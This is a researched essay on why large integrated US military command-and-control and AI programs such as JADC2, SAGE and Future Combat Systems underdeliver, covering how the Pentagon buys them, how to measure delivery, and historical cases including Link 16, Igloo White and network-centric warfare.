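# Why large integrated military AI programs underdeliver, and what the record predicts

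## What integrated military AI programs are and how the Pentagon buys them

Armed forces use satellites, drones, radars, aircraft, artillery, and headquarters computers that different organizations bought at different times, and much of this equipment cannot exchange data with the rest. The main promise of an integrated program is to make these separately built systems work as one. In recent years, the promise has also included artificial intelligence to sort the data. The United States Department of Defense has pursued such programs for decades under changing names. The current effort, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), began in 2019 and aims to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services.

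The department currently has two names. President Trump's September 2025 executive order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (White House, 2025), lets officials use "Department of War" as a secondary title, but the legal name remains "Department of Defense". In July 2026 the House passed a defense policy bill that would change the legal name too, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still used "Department of Defense" in its draft spending bill. "The Pentagon" is strictly the headquarters building, but it is also shorthand for the department under either name.

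### One target, two ways

Command and control is the military's term for how commanders learn what is happening, decide, and direct their forces. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts choosing targets as part of command and control in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

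Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher drives out of a shed. In the find step, a satellite or drone already watching the area detects it. In the fix step, staff in the air operations center, the headquarters that runs the air war, point more sensors at the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. Someone has to decide whether that is worth pulling a drone off another job. In the track step, the sensors have to keep following the truck. If they lose it, the staff go back to the fix step, or even the find step.

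In the fourth step, called "target", the staff check the launcher against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list. They estimate the collateral damage, match an available weapon to the launcher and get approval to attack. The Air Force warns that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. In the next step, "engage", the center sends the order to the crew of the chosen weapon, who must receive and understand it. Finally, the staff use the sensors again to assess whether the strike worked. The Air Force usually plans strikes three to four days ahead, but the staff must complete the same steps in minutes for a launcher that may drive off within the hour.

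GAO found that Pentagon operations centers still rely largely on what practitioners call "swivel chair" analysis, in which analysts read data from several systems on several displays and type it into another system. For example, satellite coordinates for a mobile launcher might be on one screen, drone video on a second and the list of available aircraft on a third. Analysts may have to retype the data because the feeds have different levels of secrecy or store the same facts in different formats. But each transfer takes time and gives the analyst a chance to mistype a digit, and if the launcher moves in the meantime, the position is out of date.

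The same gap exists between weapons. In *Mission (Command) Complete*, McGiffin (2024), an Army captain who teaches at West Point, gives the example of F-35 fighters and Army ground systems, which cannot share data effectively because each service developed its own systems. Even F-22 and F-35 fighters need workarounds to exchange data with each other, such as special communications gear on U-2 spy planes.

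In the integrated version, nobody has to retype data from one system into another. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a brief by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a hypothetical case that starts a little later, after the launcher has fired. Infrared sensors on a satellite or on nearby F-35s detect the launch, and their data directs other satellites to the missile. Several radio and laser links carry the missile's track to the aircraft, ships and ground batteries that might shoot it down, and the network helps operators work out which is best placed. Meanwhile, radar satellites and F-35s follow the launch truck. Commanders use one shared picture to choose between strike aircraft, ships, submarines and ground units to destroy the truck, while analysts use machine learning to search stored surveillance data for where it came from.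 CSIS prefers the term "kill web" for this because many sensors feed many weapons and much of the work happens in parallel.

CSIS also describes a scenario in which the enemy dazzles the satellites with lasers, jams the radios and hacks the ground stations. The network is a very good target because so many weapons depend on it.

Working examples are more modest than the scenario. Planners at U.S. Central Command, which covers most of the Middle East, used to get the battle plan from one group and the supply picture from another, then combine them in documents and slide decks. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office joined two large data systems in one of its regular experiments, and planners can now see immediately where a proposed operation would run into supply problems. Central Command also told GAO that it can identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24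 hours since adopting tools from these experiments. That is the command's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the extra targets were worth striking or correctly identified.

### Connecting, advising and acting alone

"Military AI" covers at least three different things. One is connecting systems, which may involve hardly any AI. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers in the Army's current attempt, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2): applications that soldiers use, a common data layer that feeds those applications, computing infrastructure that supplies storage, and radios and satellite links that carry data between users. The purpose is interoperability, meaning that systems built separately can exchange data and use it correctly. CSIS points out that interoperability comes in degrees, and that the right degree depends on its benefits and costs.

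Other software advises people. It searches video for vehicles, ranks possible targets or proposes courses of action, and a person decides. CSIS compares it to BlueDot, a civilian system that detected the emerging Covid-19 virus in December 2019 by mining health notices, social media and airline ticketing data, then left experts to judge what it found. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that fuses data for targeting and planning, is mainly advisory software, though it also does a good deal to connect data sources.

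Another category is autonomous weapon systems, which a Pentagon directive defines as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

These systems depend on different things, so grouping them together leads to bad inferences. Advisory software needs large volumes of timely sensor data, so it suffers from every weakness in the network that supplies it. A weapon that acts alone may need very little networking. McGiffin divides the kill chain by function into sensors, communicators, processors, a decider and effectors (whatever carries out the decision). In an Abrams tank, one armored hull holds all five: the optics, the crew talking to each other, the targeting computer and gunner, the tank commander and the main gun. An integrated program spreads the five across many machines, so it depends on the links between them. A self-guiding drone puts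 them back in one machine, with software as the decider. A drone program can therefore do well in the same year that a network program stalls, and the record of one is weak evidence about the other.

The categories partly overlap. McGiffin expects a finished JADC2 to manage swarms of autonomous weapons, and complains that there is little public discussion of how the Pentagon would incorporate them.

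### Two poles

Top-down integration connects systems through a central plan, standard or architecture set before the systems reach the troops. Bottom-up autonomy is the opposite approach, in which units and small firms add self-guiding functions to individual weapons or drones without waiting for a shared architecture.

A lot of real work lies between these poles, partly because each term combines who is in charge with what they are building, and the two don't always go together. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina that sends forces abroad at short notice, has been doing integration from below. It runs its own experiments on a three-month cycle, and its officials told GAO that they had developed 62 software updates in ten months of one deployment. They also said that other units find the method hard to copy because nobody has formally documented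 it. Autonomy can also come from above, as when a central office orders self-guiding drones in bulk.

NGC2 mixes the two differently. The Army laid out the four layers centrally, but it gave the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions different software prototypes and scheduled monthly trials with the 4th from August 2025 to March 2026. Trials of its stopgap predecessor, C2 Fix, led the Army to recommend tougher, waterproofed versions of its off-the-shelf kits, which had to work in mud and dense forest, a need that a central architect would probably not have started with. JADC2 is also mixed, but less successfully. McGiffin calls it a top-down concept with decentralized development, in which the Army, Navy and Air Force each build their own piece.

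### Who buys, who fights and who pays

That division of labor follows from how the department works. The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) organize, train and equip forces, and they buy most of the equipment. Wars are run by eleven combatant commands, each a headquarters that directs forces from all the services. Seven cover regions and four cover functions such as transport or cyber operations (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Orders run from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander, bypassing the service chiefs.

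The officers who need Army and Air Force systems to work together in battle are mostly not the ones who buy them. Pentagon officials have told GAO they are concerned that the services put their own programs ahead of joint ones when money is tight. Central offices have had trouble correcting for this. CSIS describes one from the 2000s that could issue policies on networking, but the services kept control of budgets, which mattered more. The services told GAO that central control of their technology budgets would cause delays and restrict their autonomy, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The newspaper also reported that the Pentagon's research and engineering office estimates it is aware of about 70 to 80 percent of what the services are developing in fields such as AI and hypersonics.

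Combatant commands get some tools of their own. GAO listed data-sharing projects at eight of the eleven commands. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion for command-and-control licenses and engineering support, chiefly for the commands. More than $1.5 billion of that would widen access to Maven. These budget figures come from a DefenseScoop story summarized in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

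A project becomes secure once it is a program of record, with its own approved line in the defense budget. Until then it depends on experimental or borrowed money that has to be found again, and a promising prototype can be dropped at this stage. The Washington Times account mentions a system for coordinating attacks across the services that stalled after prototyping with Indo-Pacific Command. JADC2 is not a program of record. The Pentagon describes it as a concept that guides other spending, although the department requested over $1.4 billion for JADC2 activities in fiscal 2025. No single office has a cost, a deadline and a performance target for the whole effort.

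The Pentagon's buying rules are more flexible than their reputation suggests. Since 2020 the department has had six acquisition pathways. The slowest suits its most expensive and complex equipment. Another gives a project five years to produce a usable prototype or put proven technology into service, and one for urgent needs allows less than two years. On the software pathway, small teams of users, testers and developers repeatedly release working software. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made this the preferred pathway for software in weapon systems. A November 2025 strategy made speed of delivery the organizing principle of all acquisition.

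The Pentagon's budget cycle typically begins more than two years before the department spends the funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on that process. A unit that discovers a useful tool in the autumn of 2024 and requests it through the ordinary cycle might not receive money until late 2026 or after, by which time the tool may be two generations old. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, criticized the process for this delay. Its defenders answer that the Pentagon can change parts of the process without Congress and can amend its requests along the way. Both points appear in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*. This defense seems fair for a program with powerful supporters, but less so for a small one.

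Congress then votes the money one year at a time, by service and by account, and is often late. If no spending bill has passed when the fiscal year starts on October 1, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that broadly holds spending at the old level and usually blocks new projects. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under one, for the first time in its history. The 2027 bill would provide about $1.07 trillion, and it was still a committee draft in mid-November 2026, six weeks into the year it covers.

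Oversight is also divided among several offices. GAO audits programs and makes recommendations, but it cannot force the Pentagon to follow them. In April 2025 it urged the Pentagon to set up a framework for guiding JADC2 investments and tracking their progress. The department agreed only in part, saying that a review process it was still setting up would serve that purpose. The department's inspector general audits and investigates from inside. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation ("the test office") oversees operational tests, in which ordinary troops try equipment under realistic combat conditions, and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. Many military trials do not meet that standard. When the Army's own test command evaluated an NGC2 event in early 2026, it judged the radio and satellite links resilient and effective but noted that the event had not stressed them to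 their full capacity.

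## How to tell whether a program underdelivered

Judging a whole program means comparing what its sponsors promised with what the troops received, and the verdict depends on which measure is used. There are five main measures. Scope compares the capability promised with the capability fielded, including the number of sites or vehicles and what each could do. Schedule compares promised dates with actual ones. Cost compares the estimate with actual spending, including spending on running the system afterward. Use is whether troops rely on the system in their ordinary work or leave it switched off and go back to phones and spreadsheets. Effect in war is whether the system helps them win fights against the enemy they actually face.

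A program can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Managers can deliver a program on time by cutting half of it. Troops may use a system every day because their commander insists, even though it doesn't help them fight. A late and expensive system may still prove useful enough to justify the delay.

### SAGE on all five

The hard case is the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), the network the U.S. Air Force built in the 1950s to stop Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent digitized data over telephone lines to direction centers, where a computer tracked the aircraft and operators assigned interceptors by pointing a light gun at targets on a screen. Each center held more than 49,000 vacuum tubes, according to The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998).

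A program that builds fewer sites than planned has not necessarily underdelivered. In December 1953 Air Defense Command told Air Force headquarters that the country needed 46 SAGE direction centers. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official history, traces the number down to 40, then 32, then 29, and only about 22 opened. Part of the drop came from a technical improvement. The Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which designed the system, found that each computer could take in more radar data than expected, so each center could cover a larger area. The real shortfall was in the early computers, which had too little memory and could follow about 100 aircraft at once instead of the specified 400. General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defense, wanted them anyway because he thought even a degraded SAGE was far better than the manual system.

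The January 1954 plan called for the first center to open at the start of 1957 and the last in January 1961. The New York sector opened on June 26, 1958, about eighteen months late. Lincoln Laboratory had fallen nearly a year behind on the master computer program because it lacked programmers and time on the prototype machine. Congress and the Pentagon also slowed funding, and by mid-1958 planners expected to finish in July 1963.

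Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, date completion to December 1961, when the center at Sioux City, Iowa, opened. So SAGE finished either eleven months late or nineteen months early, depending on which schedule one picks. The second reading is an illusion. Sioux City opened in exactly the month that the 1958 schedule gave it, but that schedule listed seven more centers after it. Take those seven from 29 and 22 remain, which matches The Computer Museum History Center's count. The Air Force appears to have finished early by dropping the end of the list. (Some accounts give 1963 instead, probably because they include a Canadian center at North Bay, Ontario, that opened that year.)

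Planners in 1954 expected SAGE's 46 direction centers to cost $1.128 billion. The Computer Museum History Center puts the system's final cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars, and MITRE's *The SAGE Story* puts it above that of the Manhattan Project. The early figure covered the direction centers and the later ones probably cover much more, so the difference doesn't show a sevenfold overrun. The communications estimates are easier to interpret. In 1956 Congress learned that SAGE's communications might cost $200 million a year, and the House Appropriations Committee was alarmed enough to send its own staff to investigate. A bulk rate from AT&T brought the estimate down to $148 million. At that rate, eight years of communications would cost more than the 1954 estimate for the centers.

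Judged by use, SAGE did well in the Air Force, which built it. MITRE, a nonprofit company spun off from MIT to engineer the system, says SAGE stayed in service until it was replaced in the 1980s. Connecting it to the Army's weapons was harder. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's antiaircraft units, objected in 1955 to letting SAGE assign targets to individual batteries. He expected the enemy to jam its radars or cut its communications, leaving the batteries no good way to divide up the targets. The Secretary of Defense ruled in 1956 that SAGE would control all the weapons but that its orders would pass through the Army's own control system, Missile Master. SAGE transmitted 1,300 bits per second and Missile Master 750, and by the end of 1957 engineers had neither the converter they needed nor a message format that both machines could read.

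Effect in war is the hardest to score because the bombers never came, but there was at least a forecast to compare with. In 1952 a group of scientists working with Lincoln estimated that the existing and planned defenses could kill at best 20 percent of attacking bombers, and that a concentrated effort might raise this to 60 or 70 percent. The next year General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress that a defense that stopped even 25 percent would be highly capable.

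In October 1961 the military tested the defenses in Sky Shield II, a simulated Soviet attack for which the government grounded civil air traffic for twelve hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Is Only a Test*. The military did not publish the results, but later disclosures put the share of bombers intercepted at about 25 percent, according to the 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*. SAGE and its interceptors met the general's standard but fell far short of the scientists'.

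One exercise is weak evidence either way. Johnson (2025) argues in *Operation Sky Shield* that the exercises exposed weaknesses in American bomber tactics and pushed crews toward flying low and alone, with more jamming, but Soviet crews could have made the same changes. Earnest, an engineer who worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960, maintains in *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (1989) and later posts that jamming would have wiped out the radars' range data and stopped the tracking programs from working. He also points out that the centers were above-ground concrete buildings, many of them on bomber bases that the Soviets would have hit first. Earnest came to despise this way of building command systems, and his posts show it. But Air Defense Command itself asked for underground centers in 1958, and the Air Force canceled them in 1960 after a Pentagon study objected to the cost.

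The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles by the time SAGE was fully operational. SAGE could do nothing against missiles. General Benjamin Chidlaw, then head of Air Defense Command, had already recommended in October 1952 that the scientists' automated system be reoriented toward ballistic missiles, with a simpler system handling bombers in the meantime. Bombers still mattered in the 1960s, but Wainstein and colleagues describe them as likely to come in a second wave, after the missiles. SAGE's buildings were not hardened and might have been destroyed before the bombers arrived.

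Defenders of SAGE usually add a sixth yardstick, its effect on the computer industry. O'Reilly's *Failure or Success?*, a chapter from a book on the SAGE computer, records this view alongside the charge that the system wasted taxpayers' money. The project did produce magnetic-core memory, an important advance in computing. It also led to other military systems. In *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, Volmar (2019) counts nearly two dozen command and control systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most of them descended from SAGE in some way. Earnest would count those systems against SAGE.

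### Why newer programs are harder to score

SAGE is at least easy to measure, since it had one purpose and a dated list of sites, which more recent programs often lack. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System began as a replacement for the E-3, an aging radar plane, and became a broad command-and-control effort. *Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress* (Sharp and Hacker, 2023) reports the complaint that the system is a new name for older programs. Whether it counts as young or very late depends on whether one dates it from the new name or from the older programs.

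People are also tempted to count a good demonstration as delivery, especially officials who need next year's money. But a demonstration shows that engineers can make something work in conditions they have chosen, and sometimes it doesn't show even that. At the end of 1953, Lincoln was preparing trials of a model air defense network on Cape Cod, with three radars and at most 64 aircraft tracks. The first real sector opened four and a half years later. After the Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired lieutenant general, publicly accused its organizers of scripting it.

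Secrecy makes it especially hard to judge a program by its cost. The Pentagon classified both its JADC2 strategy and the implementation plan, and it had published no list of the programs involved when Sharp and Hacker tried to add up the spending. They searched budget documents for keywords and settled on 23 to 25 projects, whose combined budget requests for fiscal 2024 came to between $1.4 billion and $3.5 billion. Most of that range came from doubt about whether to count a $2.1 billion Space Force line. The Pentagon released its own figure of $1.4 billion in March 2023, but outsiders can't check what it covers. Without a firm baseline, they couldn't show an overrun.

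JADC2 also can't be judged by schedule, because it is a concept without a deadline. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said in 2022 that two people asked what JADC2 is would probably give different answers. Sharp and Hacker think such vagueness is normal, even healthy, while a project is still defining its problem. That defense was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker in the effort's seventh year. An outsider can at best assess the parts that have dates and budgets. Very occasionally a concept has a deadline in its title, as did Joint Vision 2020, the Pentagon's plan from around the turn of the century for a force that shared data freely. When 2020 arrived, CSIS found the plan's objectives still "elusive."

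### Failures as programs, successes as plumbing

Another difficulty is that people remember failed programs more readily than successful ones. Future Combat Systems, the Army's canceled plan for a networked family of vehicles, is easy to recall because it has a name, a cancellation date and many audits. When an integrated system works, it becomes a box in the cockpit or an icon on a map, and people stop thinking of it as a program. Because of this selection effect, a list of integrated programs compiled from memory will contain too many failures. Such a list would skew reference-class forecasting, which predicts how a new project will go from the record of similar ones. Three systems that did deliver provide a useful check.

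Link 16 is a jam-resistant radio link over which aircraft, ships and ground batteries share the positions and identities of the aircraft they see. The Pentagon began it as a joint program in the mid-1970s. E-3 radar planes carried early terminals by the 1980s, but fighters did not get them in large numbers until around 2000, partly because the first terminals were bulky and expensive. Link 16 did worse than SAGE on schedule, but its effect was large. RAND, a research organization, studied some 12,000 sorties from Air Force mock battles in the 1990s and found that F-15s with Link 16 achieved about two and a half times the kill ratio of F-15s that relied on voice radio. The task was bounded because Link 16 used a fixed catalog of short messages, sent in fixed time slots. A fighter and a destroyer could keep entirely different internal systems as long as both could send and read those messages.

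The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability lets ships exchange raw radar measurements, so that every ship computes the same picture of the airspace. A ship can then fire at an incoming missile that its own radar can't see. Development began in the 1980s, the first ships received the equipment in the mid-1990s, and full-rate production followed in 2002. The Navy kept the task small by limiting it to air defense and putting the same processing equipment and software on every ship. The serious trouble came in 1998, when software conflicts with newer versions of the Aegis combat system, which other engineers had built, disrupted the deployment of two cruisers. The Navy spent the next few years fixing the conflicts. There is little public evidence of the system's effect in combat.

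Blue Force Tracker puts a screen, a GPS receiver and a satellite link in a vehicle or helicopter and shows the crew where friendly units are. The Army decided in 2002 to install it widely, and had it in more than a thousand vehicles and aircraft in time for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The project took longer than those dates suggest, because the software came from an Army program that had started in the mid-1990s. Still, its scope was very small. The system automatically reported only the location of friendly forces, and soldiers had to enter enemy positions by hand. It used commercial satellites and was barely connected to the rest of the vehicle, so there was very little to integrate.

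Programs seem to take longer to field when they require changes to more separately built systems. Blue Force Tracker required almost no such changes, the Navy's system required changes to one service's combat software, and Link 16 required changes to dozens of types of aircraft and ships across several services and allied countries. With only three cases, this is a guess. All three were also chosen because they succeeded, so we can't conclude from them that a narrow scope causes success. That would require looking at narrow programs that failed, which are probably the least remembered. CSIS did reach similar advice by studying failures. It recommended limiting JADC2 to the systems that find and strike targets and leaving out things like medical records and spare-parts inventories.

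The three cases show that the Pentagon can integrate some systems. Link 16 also shows why it is hard to judge a program that is still running. In 1985, a decade into the program, few fighters had it, and a critic would have had a strong case for calling it a failure.

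## Network-centric warfare, its forerunners and Future Combat Systems

Link 16, Blue Force Tracker and the Navy's radar-sharing system each did a small, well-defined job. Far more ambitious programs have a worse record, and two of them began before anyone had a theory of networked war.

### A wired trail and a thinking machine

By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam and wanted another way to stop the trucks and soldiers moving south. A Harvard law professor had suggested a barrier across Vietnam and Laos. That summer a group of university scientists called the Jasons told McNamara that the military might have a version working in about a year, mostly using equipment that already existed or was nearly ready. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the idea and expected a barrier to take six or seven divisions and up to four years. McNamara went ahead at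 an estimated cost of about $1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004).

In the summer of 1967 the Marines began building the eastern part of the barrier, a line of sensors and obstacles just south of the border between the two Vietnams. In January 1968 commanders diverted its sensors to defend the besieged base at Khe Sanh, where even the skeptical Marines found them very effective. Work on the line never resumed, and Melvin Laird, a later Secretary of Defense, canceled it in March 1969, saying that it "did not work out as expected."

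The part in Laos, known as Igloo White, did go into operation. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, the United States would not send large numbers of ground troops into neutral Laos, so aircraft dropped the sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's jungle supply route. Some sensors hung in the trees and picked up the sound of engines and voices, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibrations. Their signals were weak, so a plane circled day and night to relay them to a center in Thailand. There, two of the most powerful computers then available matched each signal to a map, and analysts worked out the convoy's speed and direction. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. The first relay mission flew on November 25, 1967, only ten weeks after the original deadline.

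The sensors could not show a truck directly, so pilots had to bomb an area where they expected one to be. Frogs, wind and thunder set off false alarms. The North Vietnamese tried to fool the sensors by herding animals along the roads and hanging pails of urine from branches. They also built a mile or two of new road a day. In 1972 their tanks came down the whole trail undetected.

The Air Force counted 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69 and 20,000 in that of 1970–71. Senate staff pointed out that the second figure was far more than the embassy thought North Vietnam owned. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent, which would reduce the 20,000 to 5,000. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later partly defended the claims because they roughly match the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported from its allies. This match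 makes the claims believable but doesn't prove them. The published figures also don't separate the trucks that Igloo White found from those that AC-130 gunships found with their own sensors. A wartime Air Force study, *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, calls the program "exceedingly costly and complex."

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, described its Strategic Computing Initiative to Congress. In a passage that Gizmodo reprinted, it said new computers might make it possible to launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions. Robert Kahn, who conceived the initiative, drew a pyramid with chip-making services at the bottom, then microelectronics, computer design and artificial intelligence, and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA planned to advance all the layers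 together and connect them. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, needed something he could sell to Congress and the armed services, so he insisted on goals with deadlines for a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system.

DARPA had spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the program by 1993, according to agency accounts cited in Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but stopped paying for it before it was finished, so Roland and Shiman had little reason to flatter the agency. They found that the program never came near general machine intelligence. DARPA canceled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Computer vision and software that imitated experts' reasoning fell short of their goals, while speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. The Navy got two useful planning systems. A logistics program called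 DART reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the AI spending, though enthusiasts tend to make such claims. DARPA then moved the money toward faster computers, and Congress never asked for a full accounting.

### Network-centric warfare as a chain of claims

In 1998 Cebrowski, a Navy vice admiral, and Garstka, a civilian adviser on the Joint Staff, turned the idea of a connected force into a general theory of war. *Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998) argued that the military should organize itself around the network rather than around individual ships, tanks and planes. They reasoned that connected units will share information and so understand the battle in the same way. In their account, these units can then coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders, which advocates call self-synchronization, and the force will act faster than its enemy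 and win more easily. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* gives a similar sequence and defines "speed of command" as turning better information into action.

Each link could fail even if the others held. Much of the early support for the theory came from business, where retailers such as Walmart had used shared sales data to beat their competitors. Marine Corps Colonel T. X. Hammes attacked this reasoning in *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He read Cebrowski and Garstka as predicting that enemies would be so outmatched that they would have to submit, and as relying on studies of companies to show it. A later essay, World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, describes the theory's appeal as a promise to remove the "fog of war," the uncertainty that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought was part of all fighting.

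The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the theory's first big test. Cebrowski, who by then ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, wrote that progress was evident there and in Afghanistan (foreword to the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*). He was assessing a theory he had helped develop, and the evidence is more mixed than he suggested.

Higher headquarters had plenty of bandwidth, but the leading units often had little. The Army's main battlefield network for moving large amounts of data dated from the Cold War and depended on relay antennas that worked only when their vehicles stopped. The leading units advanced hundreds of miles in about three weeks and often outran it. They fell back on satellite links, such as Blue Force Tracker, that could carry short messages but not much imagery.

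Sharing information gave commanders a good picture of their own side and a poor one of the enemy. On April 2 a battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge over the Euphrates, southwest of Baghdad. Headquarters warned him about one Iraqi brigade, but three attacked that night, with several thousand soldiers and dozens of armored vehicles. Marcone said in a 2004 *Technology Review* article by David Talbot that he had known almost nothing about them until they arrived. Even the picture of friendly forces had dangerous gaps. Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

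There is less evidence that units coordinated themselves. The best example is probably April 7, when Colonel David Perkins led an armored brigade into the center of Baghdad and persuaded his superiors to let him stay overnight. They could follow the brigade's position on their screens, which may have made it easier to agree, but he still asked permission through the chain of command. The air war ran largely on a central daily plan, with some aircraft held ready for targets that appeared suddenly.

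Speed did improve, at least for those aircraft, but a short kill chain helps only if the initial information is right. Also on April 7, a B-1 crew bombed a building in Baghdad where Saddam Hussein was believed to be, about twelve minutes after receiving the target. He wasn't there, and the bombs killed civilians. Human Rights Watch later counted 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders and found that none had killed its intended target.

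The Americans still took Baghdad in three weeks with few losses. But Iraq's army had been decaying since 1991 and its air force did not fly, so the Americans would almost certainly have won without Blue Force Tracker. The RAND study of F-15s with and without Link 16 is better evidence that networks can help, because it compared similar pilots in similar mock battles. But it covered just one kind of fight, in which the network had to carry only aircraft positions. By then the Army was designing a force that needed every step in the chain to work in ground combat.

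### Future Combat Systems

In 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, set a goal of putting a combat brigade of several thousand soldiers anywhere in the world within 96 hours. The Army could not do this with 70-ton tanks, so it started Future Combat Systems (FCS), the largest acquisition program it had ever planned. The Army would design an entire brigade at once, including the network and the tactics, rather than follow its usual practice of buying a better tank or howitzer and connecting it to everything else later.

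GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), an audit from that March, describes a brigade with 14 kinds of equipment plus the network, down from 18 in an earlier plan. Eight were manned vehicles, including a tank, a troop carrier, a howitzer and an ambulance, and all eight would share one chassis. The brigade would also have two drones, ground robots, sensors that soldiers could leave behind to watch an area, and a box of missiles that could be fired by remote control.

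The vehicles had to be light, so they would have much less armor than a tank. Soldiers were meant to "see first, understand first, act first, and finish decisively," hitting the enemy before it could hit them. A network failure in battle would therefore be more serious than it was for Marcone, whose soldiers had heavy tanks.

RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned after the cancellation, traces the design to two requirements that officials refused to trade away: each vehicle had to weigh under 20 tons ready for combat and fit in a C-130, a medium transport plane. Experts warned that 20 tons was too close to the C-130's maximum load. Some officials had meant the limit mainly to push designers toward lighter vehicles, but Army leaders had promoted it to Congress and the public, which made it hard to drop. The vehicles eventually grew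 from 19 tons to 29, and the Army gave up on carrying them by C-130.

#### Immature technology

Full development of FCS began in May 2003. Pentagon policy called for all critical technologies to be mature by then, but only 40 percent of the program's were even close. The Army expected to finish the rest in three years. Six years later, four still had not reached the minimum maturity level. GAO gave these figures in reports and in its June 2009 testimony, also titled *Defense Acquisitions*. Army leaders knew they were starting early, but they wanted to change the Army's culture and believed the risks were manageable, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006).

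According to RAND's study, the Army ran wargames to find problems with the concept, but officers gradually came to treat the games as proof that it worked. In 2001 the Army halved the time for writing the Future Combat Systems requirements. Engineers did not analyze most of them before development started, and some were still changing two years later. Technical support was weakest for the two most important capabilities, flying the vehicles in C-130s and giving crews real-time intelligence about the enemy.

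The software estimate for Future Combat Systems (FCS) grew from 33 million lines of code to more than 114 million. FCS also depended on equipment from other programs, at times more than a hundred. The most important were the Joint Tactical Radio System and an Army communications network called WIN-T, and both were late. For several years the managers of both programs restricted their engineers from talking to the FCS engineers, because they worried that news of technical problems would get out. By 2009 the FCS team had explored fewer than half of the required interfaces.

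#### The lead systems integrator

The Army did not think it had enough skilled people to manage Future Combat Systems, so it hired Boeing as "lead systems integrator," with Science Applications International Corporation as Boeing's subcontractor. Boeing helped write the requirements, ran the competitions for subcontractors and was responsible for making the parts work together. It also built two of the software subsystems, so it was both a supplier and the manager of suppliers.

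GAO saw some benefits in the Army's arrangement with Boeing. The Army could veto Boeing's choice of subcontractors, and it saw further down the supply chain than usual. But it was sharing decisions with a company it was supposed to supervise, and it had fewer experts than Boeing. RAND found that the Army struggled to withhold performance fees, because it controlled so much of the program that Boeing could always trace a problem to something the government had done. The Office of the Secretary of Defense might have compensated, but it did not actively oversee the program until the program's last two years or so.

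#### Cost, delay and cancellation

The Army first planned to have a working FCS brigade by December 2010. In 2005 it moved the date to December 2014, and in 2007 to August 2015. By early 2009 it had used about 60 percent of the development time and money but had only reached preliminary design, with the most expensive work still to come.

In 2003 dollars, the estimated cost of buying the equipment rose from $59.1 billion in 2003 to $92.8 billion in 2005. Almost two-thirds of the increase came from restoring equipment that the Army had earlier postponed and from reorganizing its brigades, and only 12 percent came from revised estimates. The 2007 estimate of $87.5 billion is harder to excuse because it was nearly 50 percent higher than the 2003 estimate for the same number of systems, 14. The estimate for research and development rose from $18.1 billion to $26.4 billion, and the Pentagon's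 independent cost analysts thought $32 billion to $44 billion was more likely. GAO's much-quoted total of $159 billion is higher mainly because it includes future inflation.

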